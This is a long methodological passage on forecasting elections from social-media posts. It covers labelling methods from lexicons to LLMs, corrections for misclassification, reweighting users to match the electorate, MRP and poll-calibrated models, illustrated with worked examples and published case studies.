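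One reason was that the list of 2,800 words covered less than 40% of the data. Chung and Mustafaraj then tried SentiWordNet, which has over 207,000 entries. Coverage rose to 80%, but accuracy only to 47.2%. With the longer list, the program missed "loses" in a tweet hoping that Coakley would lose, because it did not reduce words to their stems. It also scored "possible" and "really" as positive in a tweet by someone appalled that Massachusetts had elected Brown.

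Gayo-Avello and colleagues got similar results from two further checks. The lexicon labelled only 37% of the tweets in a smear campaign against Coakley as negative. When they used it to infer the opinions of about 14,000 users from their tweets, the results correlated only weakly with the politics of the members of Congress those users followed.

Poor labels can still produce a fairly low error, because with them the formula gives predictions closer to 50%. If a program labelled half the tweets about each candidate positive and half negative, without reading them, both candidates would get exactly 50%, however many tweets each had. In close races that is a good guess. This probably happened in Kentucky, where about 95% of the tweets concerned Paul, so most of Conway's 43.1% must have come from tweets about Paul that the lexicon classified as negative. The sentiment method's lower error therefore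 does not show that it measured opinion.

### Training a classifier on hand-labelled posts

A classifier uses examples that people have labelled to learn which words go with which label. Bermingham and Smeaton (2011) built one for the Irish general election of February 2011 and described each step in *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results*.

They first trained nine labellers, who received written guidelines with examples, labelled practice tweets and discussed the answers as a group. One rule was that reporting good or bad news about a party does not count as sentiment. Without it, a tweet passing on a bad poll for Labour would count as an attack on Labour. The labels were positive, negative, mixed and neutral, with options for tweets that were irrelevant or impossible to judge.

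Two people labelled some of the same tweets, to see whether the instructions gave consistent answers. The usual measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. The simple percentage of agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. If 95% of posts are neutral, two people who label almost everything neutral without reading it will agree about 90% of the time, with an alpha near 0. The Irish labellers reached 0.478, which is low. If people disagree this often about what a tweet means, a program trained on their labels cannot be expected to resolve the disagreement.

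After removing duplicates and contradictions, the researchers had 7,203 labelled examples, of which only 12% were positive. Ireland was in an economic crisis, and few people wrote anything positive about any party. The researchers removed party names from the text so that the classifier could not learn to label a post negative just because it mentioned a party that usually attracts criticism. They kept emoticons and runs of exclamation marks, which often convey tone.

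One of the classifiers the researchers tried, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs under each label. It then gives a new tweet the most probable label, based on the tweet's words and how common each label is. To test it on tweets not used in training, the researchers split the examples into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part.

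The first version of the classifier was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 50.2% for labelling every tweet neutral. But it found only 0.7% of the positive tweets, because they were rare and it almost never used that label. The researchers then retrained it in rounds, each time giving more weight to the examples the classifier had got wrong. Accuracy rose only to 65.1%, but the classifier now found 33% of the positive tweets, 69% of the negative ones and 70% of the neutral ones.

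Sentiment labels did not improve the vote-share estimate. Each party's share of positive tweets differed from its vote share by 5.8 points on average, compared with 5.6 points for its share of all tweets. Nine polls taken during the campaign were off by an average of 1.6 points.

### Reading a test score

The share of truly positive tweets that a classifier finds is its recall for that label. Its precision is the share of tweets it calls positive that really are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test posts support party A, and the classifier labels 240 posts as pro-A, 160 of them correctly. Its recall is 160 / 200, or 80%, and its precision is 160 / 240, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two:

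F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Tests of stance on tweets usually report the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", as *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) does. The neutral class affects that average only when the classifier labels a neutral post "favour" or "against", or labels one of those posts neutral.

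F1 was not designed for estimating totals. In the example, the classifier counts 240 supporters of A when there are 200, an excess of 20%. The ratio of the counted total to the true one is recall divided by precision. It cannot be calculated from F1 alone, because swapping precision and recall inverts the ratio but leaves F1 unchanged. The analyst should therefore ask for both precision and recall for every party.

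The test posts also need to resemble the posts used for the estimate. Researchers often choose test posts by keyword to get enough relevant examples, which may make the task easier. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments on gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, checked for this by retesting its models on 4,500 randomly drawn comments. The trained models stayed within a point of their earlier scores for detecting relevant comments, but an off-the-shelf abuse-detection program found only 7% of the relevant comments.

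Ranking methods by their published accuracies is risky because the studies use such different labels and test posts. Alvi et al. list a lexicon method that reached 81.6% on Nigerian forum posts in 2019 and beat five trained classifiers, although a meta-analysis they cite found that trained classifiers generally do better. The Nigerian lexicon scored twice as high as the one in Massachusetts, but that gap reflects differences in the tests as much as in the word lists.

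### Fine-tuned models and written instructions

A naive Bayes classifier can use only the words in its training examples, so it can't use "livid" if the word never occurs there. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text that "livid" and "furious" occur in similar contexts. To fine-tune one, such as Google's BERT, the analyst adds a small output layer with one score per label, feeds in the hand-labelled posts and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match those assigned by hand. Because of its earlier training, the model needs fewer labelled examples, but it still needs some for each new task. Hartman and Törnberg (2025), in *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, cite an F1 score of 75% for a fine-tuned model that detects attacks on elites, and scores for detecting emotions in political texts that range from 60%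 for sadness to 84% for anger.

With a large language model (LLM), the analyst can replace the training examples with instructions. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) gives a typical set, which defines stance, names a target, supplies the post and asks for a single word, "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". For an election estimate, the analyst should add a third answer for posts that take no side, because otherwise the model has to assign every news report to one candidate or the other. The analyst still needs hand-labelled posts, but only to test the model's labels.

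LLMs did well at this early on. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), GPT-4 inferred the party of a tweet's author more accurately than experts or crowd workers did. More recent results are mixed, mainly because the tasks tested are very different.

Huang and colleagues had an LLM write out the case for each possible label and passed its reasoning to a smaller trained model. They tested this on English tweets and their own collection of Japanese tweets, which covers the US presidential election, the war in Ukraine, tariffs and wastewater discharge. *PolitiSky24* (2025) tested LLMs on labelling stance in Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B to label the stance longer documents take on policy issues. Sucu and colleagues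 gave seven LLMs 200 posts from an American political forum where users had declared whether they were on the left or the right, and asked the LLMs which side each poster was on.

| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | English tweets, three labels | F1 84.05% |
| Huang and colleagues | Japanese tweets, four labels | F1 79.18% |
| *PolitiSky24* | Bluesky, 2024 US election | 75.7% of "favour" cases correct |
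| *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | Documents on policy issues | F1 81% for both models |
| Sucu and colleagues | English forum posts, one post alone | 34% to 42.5% correct |
| Sucu and colleagues | The same, with a summary of the author's other posts | 53.5% to 74% correct |

The forum results for single posts are below 50%, probably because the models could also answer "unknown", which never matched an author's declared side. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but many posts do not contain enough information for any model to place their authors. A summary of the author's earlier posts supplies some of the missing information, which is one reason researchers have moved on to labelling whole accounts.

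A typical mistake in *PolitiSky24* was to read a favourable news item as support for the candidate, which the Irish labellers had a rule against. In the test on policy documents, recall averaged 88% and precision 77%, so the models would overcount by roughly 14%. Precision varied by subject, from 85% on environmental protection to 69% on law and order. If one party's supporters write mostly about crime and the other's about the climate, a model like this could make more mistakes about one side.

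The five-point gap between English and Japanese may partly reflect a difference between the tests, since the Japanese one had an extra label for irrelevant tweets. In a broader comparison, Hartman and Törnberg found that GPT-4o closely matched native speakers' labels in ten European languages, from Croatian to Swedish, and outperformed conventional trained classifiers. The task was to recognise attacks on opponents, which is easier than inferring a vote. Where people mix languages within a post, analysts should score those posts separately, as *GENDIS* does.

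People also disagree about how to label many posts, which makes an LLM's errors harder to define. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students label the same texts for 14 political-science tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same LLMs ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The LLMs had trouble mostly with texts on which the students had also disagreed.

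Rewriting the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs came close to that. Two small models got worse, apparently because they could not follow the longer instructions. The students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably set a higher standard. Still, an analyst with a recent LLM will usually gain more from improving the instructions than from changing the model.

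### How labelling errors change the total

Suppose 45% of the posts that take a side support candidate A and 55% support B. A classifier recognises 80% of the pro-A posts and 70% of the pro-B posts, and assigns the rest to the wrong candidate. Out of 1,000 posts it labels as pro-A:

- 360 of the 450 posts that do support A
- 165 of the 550 posts that support B

The classifier therefore measures A's share as 52.5%, which gives the wrong winner, although it labels 74.5% of the posts correctly. A classifier that recognised only 70% of the posts on each side would be less accurate, but it would measure A's share as 48%, which gives the right winner. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias results even when accuracy is high. Here the bias comes from the difference between the two recall rates, so collecting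 more posts does not reduce it.

Equal error rates also distort the results, by pulling the measured shares towards the middle. In a two-candidate race, if the classifier mislabels 30% of each candidate's posts, a candidate with 70% of the posts is measured at 58%. The relative distortion is largest for small parties, because there are so many other posts to mistake for theirs. If 2% of posts support a party, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly assigns 5% of all other posts to the party, it measures the party's share at 6.7%.

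The analyst can undo the bias if the recall rates are known. Call A's true share *p*, the recall for pro-A posts *a* and the recall for pro-B posts *b*. The measured share *m* consists of the pro-A posts that the classifier recognises and the pro-B posts that it gets wrong:

*m* = *ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

Multiplying out gives *m* = (1 − *b*) + *p*(*a* + *b* − 1), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

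In the example, this is (0.525 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.5, or 45%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction. With a neutral label or several parties, the same reasoning gives a set of equations, one for each label.

The correction becomes unreliable when *a* + *b* is close to 1. At exactly 1, the classifier is as likely to label B's supporters "pro-A" as A's, so its labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Just above 1, small errors in the recall rates cause large errors in the corrected share. The formula can also give impossible answers. With the recall rates in the example, a measured share below 30% yields a negative number of supporters.

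Recall rates are also estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled posts. With 100 test posts from each side, this alone gives the corrected 45% a margin of error of about 12 points. Matching the 3.1-point margin of a 1,000-person poll takes about 1,500 test posts from each side. An analyst could get the same margin without a classifier by reading 1,000 randomly chosen posts, which is a better use of time when the classifier is this weak and only one estimate is needed.

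*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares such choices. Using only the hand-labelled sample avoids bias but leaves more random error. Replacing machine labels with hand labels only where they exist keeps most of the bias. Corrected estimators combine hand and machine labels. If the hand-labelled posts are a random sample of the collection, the analyst can measure how often each machine label is right and apply those rates to the full totals. With the classifier in the example, this improves the estimate about as much as hand-labelling a third more posts, and a better classifier would improve it further.

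A trained classifier saves much more work when the analyst wants a new figure every day, but those figures rely on old recall rates that may no longer be valid. A new slogan or a scandal changes how people write, and a classifier tested in August may miss more of one side's posts in October. Precision is even less stable, because it changes whenever support does. With the recall rates above, 69% of the posts labelled pro-A are correct when A has 45% support, and 80% when A has 60%. The errors may also depend on who is writing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, points out that the correction goes wrong if widely seen posts are harder to label and the estimate gives them more weight. The remedy is to draw the test posts in the same way as the posts in the estimate, with the same weights, and to repeat the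 test during the campaign.

Some posts are ambiguous and have no correct label, so correcting classifier errors cannot resolve them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, by counting all the ambiguous posts first for one side and then for the other. If 46% of posts clearly support A, 44% clearly support B and 10% could mean either, A's share lies between 46% and 56%. This range includes 50%, so we cannot tell from these posts who is ahead.

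None of this touches selection bias. The corrected figure is A's share of the posts collected, and the voters may differ.

### Estimating the proportions directly

A forecaster needs the overall proportion of posts expressing each opinion, not the label of any particular post. In 2010, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King proposed estimating these proportions directly from the words in the posts, without classifying each one. People first label a set of posts by hand. A program then measures how often each combination of words occurs in the hand-labelled posts for each opinion and in the whole collection. Finally, it looks for the mix of opinions that would produce the frequencies in the whole collection.

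One word is enough to show the principle. Suppose "change" occurs in 60% of the hand-labelled pro-A posts, in 20% of the pro-B posts and in 38% of all posts. If *p* is A's share, then

0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.38

and *p* is 45%. The program has not decided whether any single post supports A. In the notation of Ceron, Curini and colleagues (2012), in *Every tweet counts?*, the general form is

P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D)

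where S stands for the combinations of words and D for the opinions. The program observes P(S) in the full collection, takes P(S|D) from the hand-labelled posts and solves for P(D).

The algebra is the same as in the misclassification correction, with words in place of a classifier's labels. The hand-labelled posts do not need the same balance of opinion as the collection, so an analyst can label extra posts about a small party. But the method assumes that people with a given opinion use words in the same way in both sets. If B's supporters came to use "change" in 25% of their posts after the hand-labelling, its overall frequency would rise to about 41%, and the program would put A on 52%. People can recognise sarcasm in the posts they label, but the program can use those labels only if sarcastic posts have distinctive wording.

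Ceron and colleagues put the method's expected error at about 3 points. They first tried it on the popularity of seven Italian party leaders during 2011, comparing the share of positive tweets with 43 poll ratings. The polls were 5.7 points more favourable on average. The correlation between the two measures was 0.93 for Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister (seven polls), and 0.75 for the opposition leader Pier Luigi Bersani (six polls). It was close to zero for four of the other five leaders, so the method tracked the polls mainly for the two most prominent politicians.

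Ceron and colleagues used 244,000 tweets from the last nine days of the campaign to predict the run-off of the 2012 French presidential election. They correctly predicted that François Hollande would win, but their estimate of his vote share was 54.9%, 3.3 points above the actual 51.6%. The last polls were closer, at 52% to 53.5%. An estimate of 50% would also have been closer, though it would not have predicted a winner.

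The legislative election a month later was a harder test because many parties were standing. Using 79,300 tweets, the method had an MAE of 2.38 points, compared with an average of 1.23 for the polls and 1.93 for the worst poll. It overestimated the far left and underestimated the National Front, whose voters may have been less active online or less willing to declare their support. Estimates for 46 local districts were off by 2.7 to 8.2 points. The errors were larger where more people abstained, as one would expect if some of the people who tweeted did not vote.

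In *Using sentiment analysis to monitor electoral campaigns*, Ceron, Curini and Iacus (2015) applied the method to the 2012 US presidential race and both rounds of the Italian centre-left's primaries that year. They concluded that Twitter had shown a "remarkable ability" to forecast results. The French figures support a more modest claim, since the method came much closer to the result than the lexicon had in the Senate races but was less accurate than the polls.

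It is uncertain how much of that improvement comes from the method. In *Using social media to forecast electoral results*, Ceron, Curini and Iacus compared 80 forecasts and found the choice of method crucial. They also found smaller errors in countries with more internet users and proportional voting systems, so some elections were easier to forecast than others. To isolate the effect of the labelling, an analyst would have to run the lexicon, a classifier, an LLM and the Hopkins and King method on the same posts from the same election.

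## Turning labelled posts into vote shares

Once the posts are labelled, the simplest estimate of candidate A's vote share is A's share of the posts that take a side. But an election counts each person once, and only if they vote, so the analyst has to move from counting posts to counting users, and then to counting likely voters. Some researchers avoid most of this work by using existing polls to learn how posts relate to support.

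### Posts, users or likely voters

Take ten users, of whom four support candidate A and six support candidate B.

| Users | Posts by each | Total posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 supporter of A | 41 | 41 |
| 3 supporters of A | 3 | 9 |
| 6 supporters of B | 5 | 30 |

A has 50 of the 80 posts, or 62.5%, so counting posts puts A well ahead. Counting each user once gives A 40%. A's share of users is also steadier than its share of posts. If the heavy poster posts nothing for a week, A's share of posts drops to 23%, but its share of users drops only to 33%.

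To count users, the analyst needs a rule for people whose posts favour different candidates. One option is to assign each user to the candidate with the most favourable posts and leave out ties. Pooling a user's posts can also make the label more reliable. If a classifier is right about 70% of posts and its mistakes are independent, the majority label of five posts is right 84% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because someone who is sarcastic once is often sarcastic again. Only frequent posters benefit, so the analyst should measure user-level recall separately for frequent and occasional posters.

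Some users will not vote. If A's four supporters each have a 50% chance of voting and B's six each have a 70% chance, the expected votes are 2 and 4.2, and A's share falls from 40% to 32%. The analyst usually has to estimate these chances from characteristics such as age and education.

### Who uses each platform, and who posts about politics

The first five columns of figures below give the percentage of each group that uses the platform, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026. The party columns include independents who lean towards that party. The last column, from *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* (McClain, Anderson and Gelles-Watnick, 2024), gives the percentage of each platform's users who said in March 2024 that at least some of what they posted there was about politics.

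| Platform | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Republicans | Democrats | Users who post about politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 95 | 65 | 84 | 86 | – |
| Facebook | 70 | 69 | 59 | 74 | 68 | 11 |
| Instagram | 51 | 79 | 21 | 47 | 56 | 8 |
| TikTok | 37 | 65 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 7 |
| Reddit | 25 | 40 | 6 | 20 | 32 | – |
| X | 18 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 19 | 14 |

X has the highest share of users who post about politics, but relatively few people use it. If that share is still 14%, these users make up about 2.5% of American adults. The same calculation for Facebook gives nearly 8%. Bluesky's posts are the easiest to collect, but only 4% of adults used it in 2025.

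The share of people who say they post about politics depends a lot on the survey question. In June 2025, 41% of adults said they discussed politics on social media, but only 8% said they did so often, according to Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*.

People also have different reasons for speaking up or keeping quiet. McClain and colleagues found that 48% of Facebook users who post, but never about politics, wanted to avoid criticism or harassment. Among X users who posted about politics, 54% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said a major reason was that their views were welcome there. On Facebook, 12% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said the same. The same person may therefore post on one platform and stay silent on another.

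The political make-up of a platform can also change quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X. By 2025, the figures were 19% and 24%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). A year later, Democrats and Republicans used X at about the same rate.

The change is much larger among people who post. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compared the votes of all Twitter users with the same votes weighted by how much each user posted. Its data came from the American National Election Studies, large academic surveys that ask people how they voted and how often they post about politics. In the weighted figures, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 56 points in 2020. By 2024, Republicans led by about 17 points, a swing of about 73, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered them among users.

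Across the electorate, the margin moved by only 6 points between the 2020 and 2024 elections. An analyst who had measured the bias of Twitter posts in 2020 and subtracted it in 2024 would have been far off. The swing among Twitter posts is approximate, because Törnberg had to assume how many posts each survey answer stood for, such as 20 a month for people who posted several times a day.

People who felt much more warmly towards one party than the other posted the most. Pablo Barberá and Gonzalo Rivero had found something similar in nearly 70 million tweets from the 2011 Spanish and 2012 US campaigns. The people who wrote about politics were disproportionately men, city-dwellers and people with extreme ideological views.

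In Britain, Mellon and Prosser (2017) compared Twitter and Facebook users with a random sample of the population. The users were younger and better educated, and differed in turnout and vote choice. In the 2015 general election, Twitter users preferred Labour to the Conservatives by 37% to 31%, while everyone else preferred the Conservatives by 38% to 31%, according to Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible*. By 2017, Twitter users leaned considerably further left.

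### A landslide for Obama in 2008

Gayo-Avello's study of the 2008 US presidential election counted users rather than tweets, but its predictions were still badly wrong. It covered California, Texas and six swing states, with up to 100 tweets per candidate, per county, per day. It excluded Montana, which had only 105 users. The remaining data looked sound because the number of users in each state closely followed its population, and the number of tweets rose around the conventions and debates.

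Gayo-Avello tried four ways of inferring each user's vote and tested them on about 2,000 people who had declared their votes under the shared hashtag. A lexicon did best overall, inferring 61.9% of these votes correctly. The table compares Obama's percentage in the lexicon's estimates, the declared votes and the election result.

| State | Result | Estimate from tweets | Declared votes |
|---|---|---|---|
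| California | 62.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 |
| Florida | 51.4 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Indiana | 50.5 | 64.7 | 87.9 |
| Missouri | 49.9 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| North Carolina | 50.2 | 66.6 | 98.4 |
| Ohio | 52.3 | 59.8 | 86.6 |
| Texas | 44.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| **MAE (points)** | | 13.1 | 35.1 |

The paper gives 50.07% for Missouri, but that was John McCain's share of the two-party vote. McCain won Missouri narrowly and Texas easily, while the tweet-based estimates had Obama ahead in all seven states. Predicting 50% in every state would have given a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.2 points.

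Oddly, the lexicon came closer than the declared votes, which needed no labelling. The published accuracy figures suggest why, since they imply that the lexicon recognised about 64% of the declared Obama voters and 50% of the declared McCain voters. At those rates, it would put Obama on 50% in a state where every user supported McCain, and on 64% where every user supported Obama. A lead for Obama was therefore almost guaranteed, and all seven estimates were bound to be similar.

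The labelling errors also hid much of the selection bias by pulling Obama's share down from above 80%, so better labels would probably have made the estimates worse. The declared votes somewhat exaggerate this bias, because people who announce their vote under a hashtag are unusual even among Twitter users.

Gayo-Avello considered two reasons for the bias. Twitter users were younger and more urban than voters, and McCain's supporters may have used Twitter less or kept quiet about politics. Reweighting can correct for the first if the analyst knows the users' ages and where they live.

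### Reweighting users to match the electorate

Post-stratification works for users as it does for poll respondents. As a formula, it is

estimate = Σ *W*ₒ × *p*ₒ

Here *W*ₒ is group *o*'s share of voters, *p*ₒ is A's support among the users in that group, and Σ means adding up over all groups.

Suppose people under 40 make up 60% of users but 35% of voters. Suppose also that 60% of the younger users and 45% of the older ones support Candidate A.

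- Counting users equally gives 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 45 = 54%.
- Weighting by the electorate gives 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 45 = 50.25%, or about 50.3%.

Each younger user now counts as 0.58 of a person, and each older user as 1.63. A's lead has almost disappeared.

This correction assumes that, within each age group, people who post support A at the same rate as people who don't. Suppose instead that A has the support of 52% of silent voters under 40 and 40% of those over 40. Since nearly all voters are silent, A's true share is close to 0.35 × 52 + 0.65 × 40 = 44.2%. The weighted estimate is 6 points too high and gives the wrong winner. Weighting by age cannot correct for differences between posters and silent voters of the same age. The *Literary Digest* had the same problem with people who did not return their cards.

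Mellon and Prosser's British data give the assumption some support for analysts who can observe all users. The political differences between users and non-users mostly disappeared after they controlled for age, gender and education. But most users do not post about politics, and the results from Törnberg and from Barberá and Rivero suggest that those who do are more partisan. Matching on age and education probably does not remove that difference.

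Gayo-Avello reweighted users by age, but this helped only slightly. He used names and locations to find the ages of about 2,500 users in public records. People aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5% of these users but only 29% of voters. Weighting by age reduced the MAE from 13.1 to 11.6 points, but increased the error in North Carolina. The reweighted estimate still wrongly predicted that Obama would win Texas, with 63.5% of the vote. Age may have explained little of the bias, but the test could not show much either way because reweighting does not correct wrong labels.

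An analyst could also group posters by past vote, so that posters who backed the Republican last time represent everyone who did. This should help when people who post and people who don't differ mainly in party. But it requires guessing how each poster voted, and it assumes that Republican voters who don't post have changed their minds as often as those who do.

### When the groups are too small

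Dividing users by more characteristics soon leaves very few in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education, and 50 states plus the District of Columbia make 1,632 groups. With 5,000 users, the average group has about three people, and many have none.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP, gets around this by estimating all the groups together. A typical model for the probability *p* that a user supports A is

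log( *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ) = baseline + age effect + sex effect + education effect + state effect

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 0.4 when *p* is 60%. The model can estimate support among older women graduates in Montana, even if the data include no one from that group, by combining its estimates for older people, women, graduates and Montanans.

It also pulls effects estimated from few people towards the average, an adjustment known as partial pooling. For a single set of groups, a simplified version is

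group estimate = ( *n* × group's own share + *k* × overall share ) ÷ ( *n* + *k* )

where *n* is the number of users in the group. The value of *k* is small when groups differ greatly and large when they are alike. The model estimates it from the data. Suppose *k* is 16, overall support for A is 50%, and all four users in one group support A. The estimate for that group is (4 × 100 + 16 × 50) / 20 = 60%. If all 400 users in a group supported A, the estimate would be 98%, because there would be much less reason to put the result down to chance.

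In the last step, the analyst weights each group by the number of adults in it, *N*ₒ, and their estimated probability of voting, *t*ₒ:

estimate = Σ *N*ₒ *t*ₒ *p*ₒ ÷ Σ *N*ₒ *t*ₒ

Pollsters developed the method for surveys. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer (2017), in *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results*, used it to turn a national tracking poll into estimates for each state. They modelled both turnout and vote preference from gender, age, education and race. They also gave the model facts about each state, including its past turnout and party vote shares, so that estimates for states with few respondents moved towards those for similar states instead of the national average. They took the number of people in each group from the Census Bureau's 2015 American Community Survey.

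Analysts of social-media posts have to infer users' age and education, which pollsters can ask for directly. For *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, Cerina and Duch (2020) paid online workers to infer these details during the 2020 US campaign. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results and weighted its predictions to a commercial file of likely voters. Cerina later used a large language model instead of the workers.

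Cerina and Duch also added a single overall correction for online selection, because demographic weights are not enough. The size of this correction cannot be estimated from posts alone, so an analyst has to get it from a poll, a past election or an assumption. MRP makes better use of data from small groups, but it still relies on people who post resembling those with the same characteristics who do not.

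### Learning from polls which posts matter

Analysts can also estimate support without trying to make the posters representative. They take a period with both polls and posts, find the features of the posts that rise and fall with the polls, and use those features to estimate support on other days or in other places.

Suppose A averages 70% of the posts while polling at 50%, and a 10-point rise in A's share of posts usually accompanies a 2-point rise in the polls. The fitted equation is

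estimated support = 50 + 0.2 × (A's share of posts − 70)

If A's share of posts reaches 80%, the estimated vote share is 52%. The posts favour A by 20 points on average, and the equation removes that bias without identifying its cause. It works only while the relationship between posts and polls holds, and it reproduces any error in the polls. An equation fitted to the 2020 state polls would have overstated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points.

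O’Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, made an early attempt with a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. For each day, they took the tweets containing a keyword such as "obama" and calculated

sentiment ratio = tweets with a positive word ÷ tweets with a negative word

This ratio fluctuated far more than the polls, so they replaced each day's value with the average of the past *k* days. If the last three ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0, the three-day average is 1.9, so the spike on the last day has less effect. But a 15-day average takes 15 days to fully reflect a lasting change.

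With 15-day smoothing, the ratio for "obama" had a correlation of 0.73 with Obama's job approval in 2009, and both declined over the year. For the 2008 election, the ratio's correlation with his support in the polls was −0.08, so it was no use for tracking the race.

In 2008, the number of tweets containing the word "obama" had a correlation of 0.79 with Obama's support. But the number containing "mccain" was also correlated with Obama's support, at 0.74. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that both counts reflected election news, most of which was good for Obama. A model trained on that campaign could have used mentions of either candidate to predict higher support for the Democrat, a pattern that might well not hold four years later.

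*Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp, 2016) used polls to identify which words in tweets predict voters' support for a candidate. The model related 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign to how often thousands of different words occurred in each state's tweets, using over 100 million political tweets that could be assigned to a state. With more words than polls, such a model can fit every past poll by coincidence and still fail to predict new ones. Beauchamp therefore used a form of regression that keeps useful words and discards the rest, and tested it on polls that were not used to fit it.

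The tweets followed the polls and to some degree predicted them. Beauchamp told O'Connell in *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (2016) that the method worked best during and just after debates, when everyone was reacting to the same event. It picked up the surge towards Mitt Romney after the first debate and the later move away from him.

It also correctly predicted the winner in all but two of the 24 states studied. Repeating each state's 2008 result would have done at least as well, because only Indiana and North Carolina switched parties in 2012. The stronger evidence is that the tweets could estimate the next day's polls before their release.

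### What posts add once the polls are in the model

A model that includes polls should do fairly well even if the posts are worthless. To find out what the posts contribute, the analyst has to compare the model with the same model without the posts, on dates or elections that were not used to fit either version.

O'Connor and colleagues used tweets to forecast a daily Gallup index of confidence in the economy 30 days ahead. Forecasts from tweets alone had a correlation of 0.775 with the later polls, while forecasts from the poll's own past value had a correlation of 0.804. Using both raised it to 0.810, so adding tweets explained about one percentage point more of the variation than the past value alone.

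*Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) describes a similarly small gain in a study of the 2011 New Zealand election. Candidates' numbers of Facebook friends correctly predicted the winner in only 16.7% of races. A model using incumbency and similar facts was right in 88.1%, and adding the Facebook data raised this to 90.5%. These percentages correspond to 7, 37 and 38 of 42 races, so the Facebook data seems to have added one correct prediction.

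*Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) reports a more favourable result for the contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The researchers fitted their model to data from June to the start of September, then used it to predict the *New York Times* polling average seven days ahead until election day. The model's typical error was 52% smaller than the error from assuming the average would stay the same, and it predicted reversals that a straight-line projection missed.

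Part of this advantage may arise because polling averages are slow. They include interviews from previous days or weeks, so a change in opinion can appear in tweets first, even if a poll taken the same day would also show it. That is still useful in the middle of a campaign, but less so on the eve of the vote, when fresh polls are plentiful. Predicting a polling average also does not correct its errors.

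Adam Tsakalidis and colleagues built a model that combined each party's share in the polls with the number of Twitter users who mentioned it and the number who expressed a negative opinion of it. The model's forecast for the Greek election of January 2015 was more accurate than any of the 31 most recent polls or three exit polls, according to *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015).

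Combining polls can produce a forecast more accurate than any one of them, so beating every individual poll does not prove that the tweets helped. If three polls miss a party's share by +3, −2 and −2 points, their average misses by a third of a point. To show that the tweets helped, the Greek forecast would need to beat a model built from the same polls without Twitter. The team then applied the model to the British election that May. The announcement, published on polling day, described the method and its success in Greece but gave no predicted vote shares for Britain.

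In *Machine learning for nowcasting elections in Latin America*, Brito (2021) measured engagement with the candidates instead of the opinions in voters' posts. The data covered more than 65,000 posts from candidates' own Facebook, Twitter and Instagram profiles during presidential elections in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in 2018 and 2019. Brito used the public's response to these posts to measure how many people were paying attention to each candidate.

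Measuring engagement, such as likes and follows, avoids having to label sarcasm and includes people who tap "like" but never write about politics. But a like doesn't show that the person can vote in the election, and some people follow politicians they oppose. Brito trained a group of neural networks to convert the engagement measures into vote shares, using 195 polls as the correct answers, and averaged their predictions. The final estimates were at least as accurate as traditional polls. Because the networks learned from polls, only an improvement over a good average of those polls can be credited to the engagement data.

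*Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (Caballero, 2021) used the polls as its baseline. Its model combined the polls with the sentiment of tweets and the reactions to them, with extra attention to influential users, and did worse than the polls alone. Caballero thought there were too few data to reject the method. Still, adding a noisy series to a good one can easily make a forecast worse, because the model has to estimate how much weight to give the new series.

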